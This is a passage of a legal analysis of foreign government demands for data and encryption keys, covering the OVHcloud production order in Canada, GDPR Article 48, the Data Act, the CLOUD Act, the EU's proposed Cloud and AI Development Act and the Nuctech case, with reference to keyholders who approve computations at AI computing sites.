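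Fraser reads the same history as cooperation, since the foreign affiliate in the German case chose to help and no blocking statute prevented it. Someone who borrows a tool from their parents for a friend does not control the tool. The judge also referred to a 2025 Quebec ruling that required TD Bank to produce records held by a foreign subsidiary, but TD Bank was the parent company and could give its subsidiary orders, a power that a subsidiary does not have over its parent.

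As a matter of company law this seems right. But some courts treat a practical ability to obtain records as control, and a subsidiary that has always got the records it asked for looks very much like it has that ability. The ruling also gives companies a bad incentive. Fraser now thinks it is more prudent for a Canadian subsidiary to turn the police away than to pass their requests to its parent. Keyholders have the same problem. If a company's office in state A once persuades an affiliate in state B to approve something for A's police, it creates evidence that it can do so again.

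### "Virtual presence" and the Craigslist case

The French parent said that it did not operate in Canada. The judge held that the court had power over the company, relying on *Brecknell*, a 2018 decision of the British Columbia Court of Appeal, and on later cases that followed it.

In *Brecknell* the police wanted data from Craigslist, the American classified advertising site. Craigslist told them it would hand over the data if they brought a production order. Two courts refused to issue one against a company outside Canada. The Court of Appeal held that a judge could name such a company in an order if it had a "virtual presence" in Canada, meaning it did business there online without offices or staff.

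Fraser thinks *Brecknell* was wrong from the start, for reasons that go beyond the OVHcloud case:

- Craigslist had agreed to obey, so nobody with a stake in the answer was contesting the court's power. Only prosecutors argued the point until the appeal, when the court appointed an independent lawyer to assist it.
- Canadian statutes apply abroad only if parliament says so expressly, as the *Brecknell* judges themselves recognised. The Criminal Code says only that a production order has effect "throughout Canada".
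- A court cannot punish a company that has nothing in the country, and an order without that threat is really a request.

The later cases have a similar weakness. In *Love*, a 2022 Alberta decision, Facebook had already supplied the data, and the judges were deciding whether prosecutors could use it as evidence. OVHcloud's parent, by contrast, rejected Canadian jurisdiction and said French law forbade it to comply.

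Other Canadian lawyers treat the power as established. Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* describes orders against foreign companies with a virtual presence as an existing criminal investigation tool, and says many other countries have comparable tools. McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police* describes a Quebec ruling that a court could make and enforce a production order within Canada even though it is difficult to compel a company to comply abroad.

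OVHcloud was also a less sympathetic case than Craigslist in one respect, because the group has two data centres in Canada. The law professor Michael Geist (2025) says the ruling rested on the company's presence in the country. The parent company argued that its Canadian operations belonged to a separate company. The prosecution replied that the group presents itself on its website as a single worldwide business, and the judge agreed.

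Fraser thinks this confuses marketing with law. A phrase such as "our global infrastructure" does not show which company may open which file, and courts normally treat a parent and its subsidiary as separate unless there is fraud. This is a fair criticism of the reasoning about control, but it is less convincing on jurisdiction, where a judge might reasonably care whether the parent sells to Canadians, whichever company owns the servers.

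Virtual presence widens the set of keyholders a court might try to reach. A firm in B that approves computations on machines in Canada has a more direct effect there than a website does, and a Canadian judge who followed *Brecknell* could well treat those approvals as presence. The order might still have no force against a keyholder who owns nothing in Canada.

### The weight of French law

Canadian judges may vary or revoke a production order if the data is "otherwise protected from disclosure by law". In the OVHcloud case, the judge accepted SISSE's statement that the French law applied. But she found that France had rarely enforced it, that there was no "real risk" of prosecution, and that courts in other countries had treated it as an "empty vessel". The prosecution's argument was easy to make because there had been only one known conviction under the law in more than fifty years.

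Fraser objects that people must obey a law even if prosecutors seldom use it, as they must obey dozens of neglected Canadian statutes. That is true, but the judge had already accepted that the French law applied. She still had to decide how far an Ontario court should defer to it, and the likelihood of punishment is relevant to that decision, as it is in the American balancing test.

A better objection is that the past enforcement record may have understated the risk to OVHcloud. SISSE had told the company twice that disclosure would break the law, so managers who then handed over the data could not have claimed to misunderstand it. But French prosecutors might have been reluctant to charge one of the country's best-known technology companies for obeying an allied country's court. Because of the 2022 decree, the company had two official letters to show the judge, but it could not cite a case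 in which France had punished a company for doing what she was about to order.

The ruling is also in some tension with Ontario's own law. Fraser remarks that Canadians would be offended if a French or Chinese court told a company in Toronto to break Canadian law. Ontario's legislature objected to much the same thing in 1947 and passed a ban that is still in force.

### The treaty route and the final balance

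The judge held that the police did not have to use mutual legal assistance. She reasoned that it can be slow and does not rule out an ordinary domestic order. The US Supreme Court had taken a similar view of the Hague Evidence Convention in *Aérospatiale*.

Fraser's criticism is hardest to answer on delay. Delay is a good reason to bypass the treaty process when nobody knows whether the other state will reply, but France had promised to hurry, and OVHcloud (2026) puts the expected time at weeks. The police also knew that the data existed and that the company had preserved it.

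It is harder to say why the police still insisted on the order. A police force that expects to often need foreign data may not want a second government checking each request, and may accept some delay in one case to set a precedent.

Last, the judge weighed the competing interests. Techzine's *Canadian court may threaten European sovereignty* quotes her as writing that "the Court must balance the interests of the state and the respondent." She concluded that the national security interest outweighed concerns about comity, given how small she thought the French risk was.

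This seems to give too much weight to the Canadian side. National security was a reason for the police to have the data, and the French government had offered to get it to them. The order's only gains were getting the data sooner, perhaps by a few weeks, and avoiding French review. The judge could have weighed those gains against the harm of ordering a company that nobody suspected of a crime to break its own country's law. She might still have upheld the order, but the case for it would have looked weaker.

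### From judicial review to criminal charges

The judge gave the companies until 27 October 2025 to produce the data. At the end of that month, their lawyers asked the Ontario Superior Court of Justice to review the decision and suspend the order in the meantime. They argued that Canadian courts should avoid ordering the citizens of friendly states to commit crimes at home, especially when a treaty offers another way to get the data.

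The dispute then reached the French parliament. Bastien Lachaud, a member of the Assemblée nationale for the left-wing party La France insoumise, asked the government what it would do to protect the company and data held in France. His written question, *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud*, was published in December 2025.

In its reply, published in March 2026, the government declined to comment on a case pending abroad. It confirmed that the 1968 law is meant to cover foreign demands for data on servers in France, and said that such demands should respect the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime. SISSE can issue opinions and use diplomatic channels, such as asking a liaison magistrate, a French judicial official who works with foreign authorities, to explain the law to them. The government also said it was trying to make SISSE better known.

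None of these measures would cover a fine against OVHcloud or stop a Canadian trial. The reply also did not say that France would start prosecuting companies that disclose data illegally, although the defence had failed in Ontario because of the lack of prosecutions.

That same month, Canadian lawyers were discussing Bill C-22. According to Geist (2026), the bill would let a judge authorise police to ask a foreign company for subscriber information or transmission data if the police have reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. The company would have no legal duty to answer because, Geist explains, a Canadian court cannot issue a binding order in this situation. This claim is hard to reconcile with the order against OVHcloud's parent.

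However, the bill would not solve a French company's problem, because the ban in Article 1 bis of the French law applies whether a court compels the company or a police officer merely asks. A voluntary answer would arguably look worse in France than a forced one, since the company could not plead that it had no choice.

On 31 July 2026, more than two years after the original order, OVHcloud announced that Canadian authorities had charged both the parent and the subsidiary with failing to comply with a production order and with obstruction of justice. It said that it had acted in good faith and would contest the charges. Neither this statement nor CyberInsider's *OVHcloud charged in Canada over customer data production order*, a trade-press report based on it, mentions how the judicial review ended. There was no public sign of a verdict by early December 2026.

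At a criminal trial, OVHcloud could raise French law again, this time as a reason not to punish it for failing to comply. A Canadian judge might treat the validity of the order and the punishment for disobeying it as separate questions, as the US Supreme Court did in *Rogers*, the Interhandel case. It would help OVHcloud that it preserved the data and that France was ready to deliver it. Those facts also make the obstruction charge surprising, though the company's statement gives only one side.

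The defence would have the same drawback as the vitamin makers' did, because the more OVHcloud relies on SISSE's letters, the more its refusal looks like a decision of the French government.

### What France was protecting

The French authorities objected to the RCMP taking the data without asking them, but not to the RCMP having it. In this case the blocking statute determined how the data would travel and who would approve the transfer, but it did not guarantee secrecy for OVHcloud's customers.

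OVHcloud relied on a French law that binds French companies, but its founder and chief executive, Octave Klaba, described a different principle, based on where the data is stored. He said that customers rely on OVHcloud to keep their data under the laws of the place where it resides. For data in France, those laws include a procedure for giving it to foreign police. Some of the data that the RCMP wanted was in Britain and Australia, so on Klaba's principle the police should have asked the British and Australian authorities for it.

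Suppose the RCMP had wanted a key to a computing site from a keyholder in France, and the keyholder refused because they thought its use would be dangerous. The 1968 law might support the refusal as long as Canada made the demand directly. But if Canada sent a treaty request and a French magistrate agreed that the key was evidence, the magistrate could order the keyholder to surrender it. The keyholder's concern about danger would matter only if the magistrate shared it, and French law would then punish a refusal it had previously supported.

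Requiring a treaty request can still be worthwhile. The request has to give reasons, officials in a second country read them, and the keyholder gains time to object. This helps most against a demand that A would be embarrassed to explain, and much less against an ally's demand backed by a plausible national security case, which is the kind France offered to speed up.

In the earlier example of a site with five keyholders, A needs only one more key, its third, and wants it from the keyholder in B. If B behaves as France did, A can ask B's government to obtain the key, provided A can present it as evidence. The keyholder in B is then an independent check on A only while the two governments disagree.

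The French offer depended on having something to hand over. If the demand had been for an approval, France would have needed a law that let it order that approval.

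## GDPR Article 48 and European custody of data and keys

OVHcloud defended itself with a French statute, but subscriber details are often personal data, which the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also covers. Article 48 of the GDPR deals with foreign orders and carries far larger fines than the French law. A newer EU law, the Data Act, has a similar clause for other kinds of data. Neither EU law does much about an American company that can open files stored in Dublin from an office in Seattle, so some European customers now withhold their encryption keys from their American providers.

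### What Article 48 does to a foreign order

Article 48 applies when a court or administrative authority outside the EU orders a company to transfer or disclose personal data (information about an identifiable person). The order "may only be recognised or enforceable in any manner" if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, between the foreign state and the EU or a member state. This rule is "without prejudice to other grounds for transfer" in the same chapter of the GDPR.

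Article 48's wording on recognition and enforcement mainly binds European courts and officials. If a judge in Ohio orders a company in Lyon to produce its customer files, no French bailiff may enforce the order, but the judge can still fine the company's American subsidiary. The rule changes little, because foreign judgments already have no legal effect in another country without an agreement. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, makes this point in a footnote to its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025).

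The EDPB reads Article 48 as covering any official request from a foreign authority, whatever the authority calls it and whether it comes from the police, a tax office or a medicines regulator. Any way of making the data accessible also counts as disclosure. On that reading, a company that gives a foreign agent the key to a database of personal data has presumably disclosed the data.

The agreement has to allow foreign authorities to approach companies directly, but most treaties only let governments deal with each other. The EDPB knew of few exceptions in June 2025, and the one it named, a protocol to the Budapest Convention, was not yet in force. Where an ordinary mutual legal assistance treaty exists, companies should generally refuse a direct request and refer the authority to the treaty.

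Under Article 48, a foreign order to transfer data has no force in Europe unless a treaty supports it. The article is not an absolute ban, because its final phrase lets a company send the data if it has another lawful ground for doing so.

### Two steps before any data leaves

Under the EDPB's two-step test, the company needs a legal basis for such a transfer under Article 6, which lists the permitted reasons for processing personal data, and then a ground under Chapter V for sending the data abroad. A foreign order provides neither the legal basis nor the ground for transfer. The test is the same whether or not the company faces a penalty for refusing, whereas the Swiss rules treat voluntary and compelled disclosure differently.

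Suppose an American prosecutor serves an order for a customer's files on a French cloud company with an office in New York. The cloud company normally handles the files on the customer's behalf, so it must inform the customer and should follow the customer's instructions. Only EU or national law can excuse it from telling the customer, so an American gag order does not. If the company wants to comply, few of the legal bases in Article 6 will fit:

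- A legal obligation counts only if an international agreement gives the order that effect in Europe.
- Consent is usually unsuitable when a state is using its official powers, and the basis for performing a contract is not available at all.
- Someone's vital interests can justify disclosure in specific emergencies, such as a request about an abducted child.
- The company's own legitimate interests may be enough in exceptional circumstances, if they outweigh the rights of the people in the files.

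A company that fears foreign sanctions would turn to the last of these. But the EDPB has previously concluded, in one law enforcement situation, that people's rights would override a company's interest in avoiding such sanctions, so fear of contempt in state A is a weak reason to comply.

A transfer can meet the second step through an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a foreign country protects personal data well enough, or through safeguards in a binding agreement. Without either, Article 49 permits some transfers for important reasons of public interest or for legal claims. The EDPB wants these exceptions read narrowly and used mainly for occasional transfers. The company in Lyon would probably fail one of the two steps, though a transfer in a well-documented emergency could pass both.

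If the prosecutor instead serves the order on an American parent company, which then asks its Irish subsidiary for the files, Article 48 no longer applies, because the order went to a company in the prosecutor's own country. The subsidiary is still making a transfer and must pass both steps. The second is now easier, because the EU has an adequacy decision for American companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, and the parent may well be a member. The first remains difficult, because the order binds the parent and not the subsidiary.

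A company that transfers data unlawfully can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Even €20 million is more than two hundred times the maximum fine for a company under the French blocking statute. In 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending European users' data to the United States. That case was about routine transfers, however, and a company deciding whether to answer a single foreign court order has little enforcement history to go on.

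No minister can waive these rules for a particular order. The company applies the test itself, and an independent regulator may later disagree. A refusal under the GDPR therefore looks less like government policy than OVHcloud's refusal did, and an American judge may respect it more for that reason. But the test is about privacy, so if a keyholder thinks a computation is dangerous, nothing in Article 6 or Chapter V makes that danger relevant unless personal data is involved.

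### Weights, keys and approvals

Much of what matters at an AI computing site is not personal data. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, usually fall outside the GDPR, although the EDPB said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A signing key is a long random number, though a lawyer could argue that it is personal data because it relates to the one person who holds it. Even then, the GDPR would protect the holder's privacy and not the computing site, and people are free to hand over data about themselves.

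Article 48 does not cover action demands, such as an order to give an approval. It would apply if A demanded the log of who approved each training run, since the log names people. It would probably also apply to a demand for a key that unlocks users' conversations with a model.

### Article 32 of the Data Act

The Data Act fills part of this gap. Since September 2025 its Article 32 has applied to non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU, which would normally include model weights on a European server. The article requires providers to take technical, legal and organisational measures to prevent foreign government access that would conflict with EU or national law, and it repeats the treaty rule of GDPR Article 48 almost word for word.

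It is more specific than the GDPR about what happens without a treaty. If obeying a foreign order risks breaking EU or national law, the provider may hand over the data only under three conditions:

- The foreign legal system requires such orders to give reasons, to be proportionate and to be specific, for example by naming suspects or offences.
- A foreign court can review the provider's reasoned objection.
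- That court has the power to take account of the interests that EU or national law protects.

The provider can ask a national authority whether the order meets these conditions, and must ask if it thinks national security or defence interests are at stake. If the authority finds that the order does not meet them, or does not answer within a month, the provider may refuse. If the order meets them, the provider must hand over as little as the order permits and must normally warn the customer first.

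An ordinary American search warrant would probably satisfy Article 32, because a judge issues it on evidence of a particular crime, the provider can object, and the court can consider comity. Orders under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications, would be less likely to satisfy it, because no judge approves each target. Article 32 thus protects better against vague or secret demands than against carefully argued ones.

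It also binds only cloud providers, so it does not cover an independent keyholder who lives in Bonn and approves computations from a laptop. The keyholder's approval is also not data that anyone holds. Member states set the penalties, so the GDPR's fines of up to €20 million do not automatically apply.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package, known as the digital omnibus, that would merge several older laws into the Data Act, including one with a nearly identical clause on foreign access. The package would also change the definition of personal data, and critics expect the new definition to be narrower. That could move some data from Article 48 of the GDPR to Article 32 of the Data Act, where penalties depend on national law. In May 2026, while lawmakers were still debating the omnibus, Cyrielle Chatelain, rapporteur of a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence, told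 American cloud companies that the new definition worried her more than duplicate paperwork, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026). In June the Commission used the treaty rule and the three conditions as a standard in another proposal, so it apparently intends to keep them.

### Microsoft's servers in Dublin

The dispute that shaped American law on data stored abroad began in December 2013, when a federal magistrate in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft kept the emails in Dublin, but its staff could retrieve them from the United States. It handed over the account details stored in the United States, refused to produce the emails and accepted a contempt order so that it could appeal. Ireland told the appeals court it would consider a treaty request as quickly as possible, much as France later did in the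 OVHcloud case.

Microsoft won in 2016 because the appeals court held that the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the American law under which the magistrate had issued the warrant, did not cover data in other countries. The US government took the case to the Supreme Court, where the European Commission filed a brief explaining Article 48. The Commission described treaties as the preferred route for transfers but accepted that the GDPR might permit a transfer on other grounds.

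In March 2018, a few weeks after the justices heard argument, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers of email, messaging and cloud services to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the Act, and the Court declared the case moot without deciding it.

The rule applies to any such provider within reach of American courts, including a European one that does enough business in the United States. Corine de Bilbao, the head of Microsoft France, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that prosecutors can obtain content only after a judge finds probable cause to believe it contains evidence of a serious crime. She also pointed out that the EU adopted a similar law in 2023, under which authorities in one member state can order a cloud provider to produce evidence wherever that evidence is stored. This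 makes it hard for European governments to object to the principle of the American rule, though they can still object to its use against data in Europe.

The CLOUD Act gives providers a narrow way to resist an order that conflicts with foreign law. A provider has 14 days to ask the court to modify or quash the order. The motion covers only the contents of communications, and only if the provider reasonably believes that the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States. Disclosure must also create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government", one that has a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States and gives providers similar rights. Even then, the judge must find that the interests of justice favour the provider.

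In mid-2025 the EU had no such agreement, so a provider that feared a GDPR fine could not use the motion. It had to rely on ordinary comity and the balancing factors that usually favour disclosure. This is rather perverse, because the motion protects the laws of governments that have already agreed to direct requests and presumably have the least reason to object.

### What Microsoft and its rivals said under oath

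On 10 June 2025, French senators questioned Microsoft about the data that schools and town halls entrust to it through UGAP, the French public purchasing body. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, could not guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never reach American authorities without French consent. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes the testimony: "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

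Carniaux later left the company. When the chair of the 2026 inquiry suggested that Carniaux had lost his job because of his testimony, de Bilbao denied any connection. The inquiry then asked Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which together hold about 70% of the European cloud market, what they would do if an American judge upheld an order and they had no appeals left.

Google's representative said the company cooperates with judges in every country where it operates, including judges in the United States. De Bilbao replied that Microsoft challenges such orders in court, that it had never passed on the data of a European public administration, and that there had been one case in three years involving a private company. AWS said the situation had not arisen. Two companies refused to answer yes or no, and Chatelain took that as a yes.

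She was surely right, because a company cannot defy a final order of its home courts for long, whatever it has promised European customers in its contracts. The record suggests that such orders are rare, but it covers a period in which prosecutors mostly wanted evidence of ordinary crimes. We can infer little from it about a demand for something as valuable as a frontier model's weights.

### A key held in Europe

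Microsoft and AWS both had a better argument, that a company cannot hand over readable data without the encryption keys. De Bilbao said Microsoft cannot supply such data when the customer keeps the keys in its own vault. AWS customers can store theirs with outside companies such as Thales, the French defence group.

In a typical arrangement, the American provider stores encrypted files, and a European company keeps the key in its own hardware. When the customer opens a file, the provider's software sends a request to the key company, which checks it against its rules and unlocks the file. The file stays readable while the software works on it. This is a 2-of-2 threshold arrangement, because neither the provider nor the key company can open the file alone.

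| Who holds the keys | What an American order to the provider yields | What still depends on the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Readable files | Everything |
| The customer, but inside the provider's key service | Probably readable files, since the provider's systems can use the key | Nearly everything |
| A separate European company | Encrypted files and metadata, and perhaps files in use | Software, administrators and updates |
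| A European company that also runs the service on its own machines | Little or nothing | New software and security fixes |

Even in the third arrangement, the provider can hand over metadata, such as who holds an account and when they used it. The RCMP asked OVHcloud for this kind of information, so keeping the keys outside OVHcloud would not have helped its customers.

An outside key company doesn't help either if state A can pressure it too. Thales has a substantial business in the United States, and an American court could order it to surrender a key. Such orders have some precedent. In 2013 a federal judge made Lavabit, a small American email company, give the FBI the encryption keys that protected all its users, although the investigation concerned one account. The owner complied and closed the service. An appeals court upheld a contempt finding in the case without deciding whether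 the law allowed the demand, because the owner had not raised his main objections in time.

Thales would be in a stronger position than Lavabit, since it could cite the French blocking statute and, if the files contained personal data, Article 48.

Key custody can also let a European company stop an AI site from running a model, which disclosure laws alone cannot do. Suppose an American operator runs the machines, but the model's weights are encrypted and the European company holds the key. If A orders the operator to run the model, the operator cannot comply until the company unlocks the weights. The company holds only a piece of data, but it can veto an action until the unlocked weights are in the machines' memory. It cannot prevent a shutdown, because the operator can switch the machines off on A's orders without the key.

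### Updates and administrators

Files are most exposed while software is using them, because someone who administers the machine may be able to copy them from memory. Confidential computing, a set of processor features, encrypts the memory so that administrators cannot read it. AWS says its Nitro security system prevents any of its operators from reaching customers' data.

American companies write and update much of the software behind these protections, and a court might order one of them to change it. In 2016 a magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, but the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case before an appeals court ruled on whether American law permits such orders. An order to alter cloud software would be an action demand, and an engineer could carry it out in Seattle,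 where a European blocking statute has little practical force.

The key company might not notice the change, because altered software can send a normal request for a file. Confidential computing is a partial remedy because the processor can prove which version of the software it is running, and the key company can release the key only to versions that its own engineers have inspected. The company then has to inspect every update, and known security holes stay open until it finishes.

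A more thorough answer is for a European company to run the whole service. S3NS, a Thales subsidiary, operates a cloud that uses Google's technology, and Google has an observer's seat at the company but no vote or veto. France's cybersecurity agency granted S3NS the SecNumCloud security qualification for sensitive data on 17 December 2025, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*. Google's representative told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that this took five years. Orange and Capgemini have set up a similar company, Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology but did not yet have the qualification in May 2026.

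An order to Google should not produce any S3NS customer data, because Google does not possess or control that data. The US government could still forbid Google to supply new software to S3NS. French rules require a plan for that event, and S3NS could keep running the software it already has, but Google's representative conceded that nothing about such a break would be simple.

AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, has European staff and its own copy of the source code. AWS says the service could keep running if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world, and it promises customers twelve months' notice before ending any service. These measures seriously address the fear of a sudden shutdown, but they offer weaker protection against the CLOUD Act because AWS still owns the service and an American judge could decide that the parent company controls what its subsidiary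 holds.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission wants to make some of these precautions compulsory for public bodies. Its proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (3 June 2026) would create four assurance levels for cloud services. Governments would assess which of their activities matter for public order, and those activities would need a service at level 2 or above. Other public bodies would need level 1. Exceptions would apply where no suitable service exists or the cost would be disproportionate.

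The criteria appear in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026):

- **Level 1:** The provider has its legal base, infrastructure and customer data in the EU.
- **Level 2:** A foreign owner is acceptable if the provider can show that no foreign state can reach customer data or disrupt the service. It must also block remote features, including in updates, that could sabotage the system.
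- **Level 3:** The provider must be free of foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country, and its staff must be EU citizens.
- **Level 4:** No exception exists for approved countries, and no foreign company may have effective control over how the software develops.

An American-owned provider cannot promise to disobey an American court, so at level 2 it would have to show that it is technically unable to comply. Having an outside party hold the keys would be good evidence of that. Level 4 might exclude even S3NS while Google decides how the underlying software evolves. The criteria do not cover hardware, so a level 4 service could still run entirely on American chips.

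Unlike the GDPR and the Data Act, the proposal deals with keys directly. Its guidance for auditors counts the cryptographic material behind a service as an asset, and the provider must keep its assets in the EU. At level 2 and above, European providers must also keep foreign subsidiaries legally and technically separate. This separation would have supported OVHcloud's claim that its Montreal subsidiary did not control the group's data.

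The Act would steer sensitive work towards providers that foreign governments find harder to compel. Unlike a blocking statute, it would not punish anyone for obeying a foreign order. Its weakness is that the upper levels depend mainly on who controls a provider, so a wholly European company that earns a third of its revenue in the United States could reach level 4 and still have a great deal to lose in an American court.

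Member states would choose the level for each activity, and the Commission could overrule them. The Commission would also decide which foreign countries qualify for the level 3 exception, and could withdraw its approval. To qualify, a country must, among other things, have no power over its providers that conflicts with Article 32 of the Data Act. According to *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* (Geist, 2026), the American technology lobby argues that no major technology-producing country meets the conditions. Canada hopes to be approved, and a leaked draft for its October 2026 summit with the EU included the plan. Its case is harder to make because Canadian prosecutors are pursuing OVHcloud for following French law.

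Some foreign companies call the Act discriminatory, whereas *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) concludes that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help public buyers build up European alternatives. That seems plausible, since level 2 leaves room for American-owned services and each government would decide how much of its work needs a higher level.

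The Act was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, when the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) was last updated. After adoption, governments would have a year to do their first assessments and then up to another year to switch services. Private companies in critical sectors could do similar assessments, and the Commission could require some of them to. A private AI developer could buy a level 4 service for its own computing site, but the proposal would not require it to.

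## China's Data Security Law and the European subsidy investigations

The EU tells its own companies not to hand over data merely because a foreign authority orders it, but its investigators make similar demands of foreign companies. In April 2024 the European Commission asked the Polish and Dutch subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, for employees' emails that the group kept in China. The subsidiaries refused because Chinese law requires official approval before anyone in China gives such data to a foreign authority. EU judges declined to suspend the demand, and in May 2026 the Chinese government banned compliance with it outright. By then Nuctech had argued its case alone for two years, so the dispute is an unusual chance to compare a company's own refusal with one backed by its government.

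### What Chinese law forbids

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies unless the "competent authorities" approve. The law defines data as any record of information, so the ban covers technical files as well as personal details. The Chinese term for law enforcement includes administrative regulators, so the ban probably applies to requests from the European Commission's subsidy investigators.

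Two other laws contain similar bans:

| Law | Who it binds | What needs approval | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 (2021) | Organisations and individuals in China | Giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies | 5 million yuan and loss of licences; 500,000 yuan for a responsible manager |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 (2021) | Those who decide how to handle personal information | Giving personal information stored in China to the same bodies | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover; 1 million yuan for a responsible manager |
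| International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law, Article 4 (2018) | Institutions, organisations and individuals in China | Giving foreign states evidence or assistance for criminal cases | None in the law itself |

The maximum fine under Article 36 is 5 million yuan, roughly €600,000, if the disclosure has serious consequences, and 1 million yuan otherwise. Article 36 does not provide for prison sentences, but Nuctech also relied on China's state secrets law, which does. According to the EU General Court's *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the company described sentences of up to seven years for sending state secrets abroad without permission.

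Article 36 is better suited to demands for keys than the French or British statutes are. Cryptographic keys and model weights on a server in Shanghai are records of information stored in China. Giving either to a foreign prosecutor without approval would break the law, whatever the prosecutor wanted them for.

Article 36, like the other disclosure laws, is hard to apply to an approval. A keyholder in Shanghai who obeyed A's order to approve a training run would send the approval to the site's operator, not to a court or the police. A Chinese prosecutor would have to argue that sending it indirectly gives data to a foreign authority.

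### Asking for permission

The Data Security Law does not specify which authority gives approval, what an application must contain or how long a decision should take, so a company facing a foreign regulator may first have to find out which ministry to ask. The 2018 law is somewhat clearer. Its competent authorities include the supreme court, the chief prosecutor's office, the anti-corruption commission and the ministries of public security and state security, each within its own field. In civil cases, the Justice Ministry handles requests under the Hague Evidence Convention.

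Few decisions on such applications are public, so a keyholder can't easily estimate the chance of approval. American judges expected little from the official channel when they held three Chinese banks in contempt. In the best-known case in which China relaxed its position, the Chinese and American governments negotiated access to the audit papers of companies listed in New York.

Nuctech's case adds little. VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), a note by the law firm that represents Nuctech, says that exporting the emails required prior approval from the competent Chinese authority. But the company gave the EU courts no evidence that it had applied for approval.

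### Twenty-one mailboxes

The Commission was investigating under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a 2022 EU law against competition-distorting subsidies from non-EU governments. The law lets the Commission open a case on its own initiative, enter a company's premises without warning and examine its records. The Nuctech inspections, from 23 to 26 April 2024, were the Commission's first under this law.

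The two subsidiaries belong to a Hong Kong company, whose ultimate parent is listed in Shanghai. Inspectors asked for the mailboxes of several employees who were Chinese citizens. The subsidiaries replied that these were on the parent company's servers in China. The Commission told them to make sure nobody deleted the emails. On 8 May it repeated its demand for the mailboxes, and it later set the deadline at 27 May. On 29 May the subsidiaries asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the inspection decision and the demands that followed, and to suspend them in the meantime.

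Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for Foreign Subsidies*, a legal blog post, explains that the Commission can fine an uncooperative company up to 1% of its previous year's turnover and add a periodic penalty of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. A group that earns €1 billion a year could therefore owe up to €10 million at once and then about €137,000 a day. At that rate, the daily penalty would exceed the largest fine under Article 36 within five days. If the company cared only about fines, it would hand over the emails, but the risk of losing its licences in China, or of a manager going to prison there, could easily lead it to refuse.

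### Why the EU courts would not suspend the demand

A company that wants an EU judge to suspend a decision must show that it has an arguable case and that waiting for the final judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The judge may also weigh the competing interests. On 12 August 2024 the president of the General Court found against Nuctech on all three points.

The president saw nothing new in the Commission's approach. Competition investigators have long demanded records from foreign companies whose conduct has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. If they could not demand such records, companies would store their data abroad to obstruct investigations.

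Nuctech also failed to explain why its subsidiaries could not open the emails. It did not deny that laptops in the European offices could connect to the Chinese servers, but said that the parent company was the right one to answer and had to take Chinese law into account. The president did not see why Chinese law should prevent companies established in Poland and the Netherlands from responding. This was a weakness in Nuctech's case because Article 36 binds people and organisations inside China. It does not obviously stop an employee in Warsaw from opening a mailbox, even if it might stop an administrator in Beijing from copying one.

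On harm, the president observed that each Chinese provision Nuctech cited forbade disclosure only without prior approval. Nuctech had not shown that it had sought approval and been refused, nor had it suggested another lawful way to supply the information. The administrative penalties it described were mostly fines, which the EU could reimburse if Nuctech eventually won, and nothing showed that they would threaten its survival. The prison sentences applied only to state secrets, and Nuctech had not shown that any of the mailboxes contained them.

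That last requirement is awkward for a company, which can hardly describe state secrets to a foreign court. But the company could have asked a Chinese ministry to certify that the mailboxes contained some. As in the Interhandel case in the United States, the judge expected the company to go to its own government before claiming that it could not comply.

When weighing the interests, the president also wrote that companies that choose to do business in the EU "cannot, in principle, rely on the rules of a third State" to resist EU law. The employees used these mailboxes for their daily work in Europe. Letting Nuctech withhold them would also have given foreign-owned companies an advantage over European rivals, which have to open theirs.

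The vice-president of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed Nuctech's appeal on narrower grounds on 21 March 2025. *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, says that the vice-president treated the risk of Chinese fines as essentially financial and found that Nuctech's claims about business suspensions, lost licences and criminal punishment lacked evidence or were too uncertain. This was enough to decide the appeal, so the vice-president did not rule on whether Nuctech had an arguable case or whose interests should prevail. The broad statement about the rules of third states therefore comes from a provisional order by one judge.

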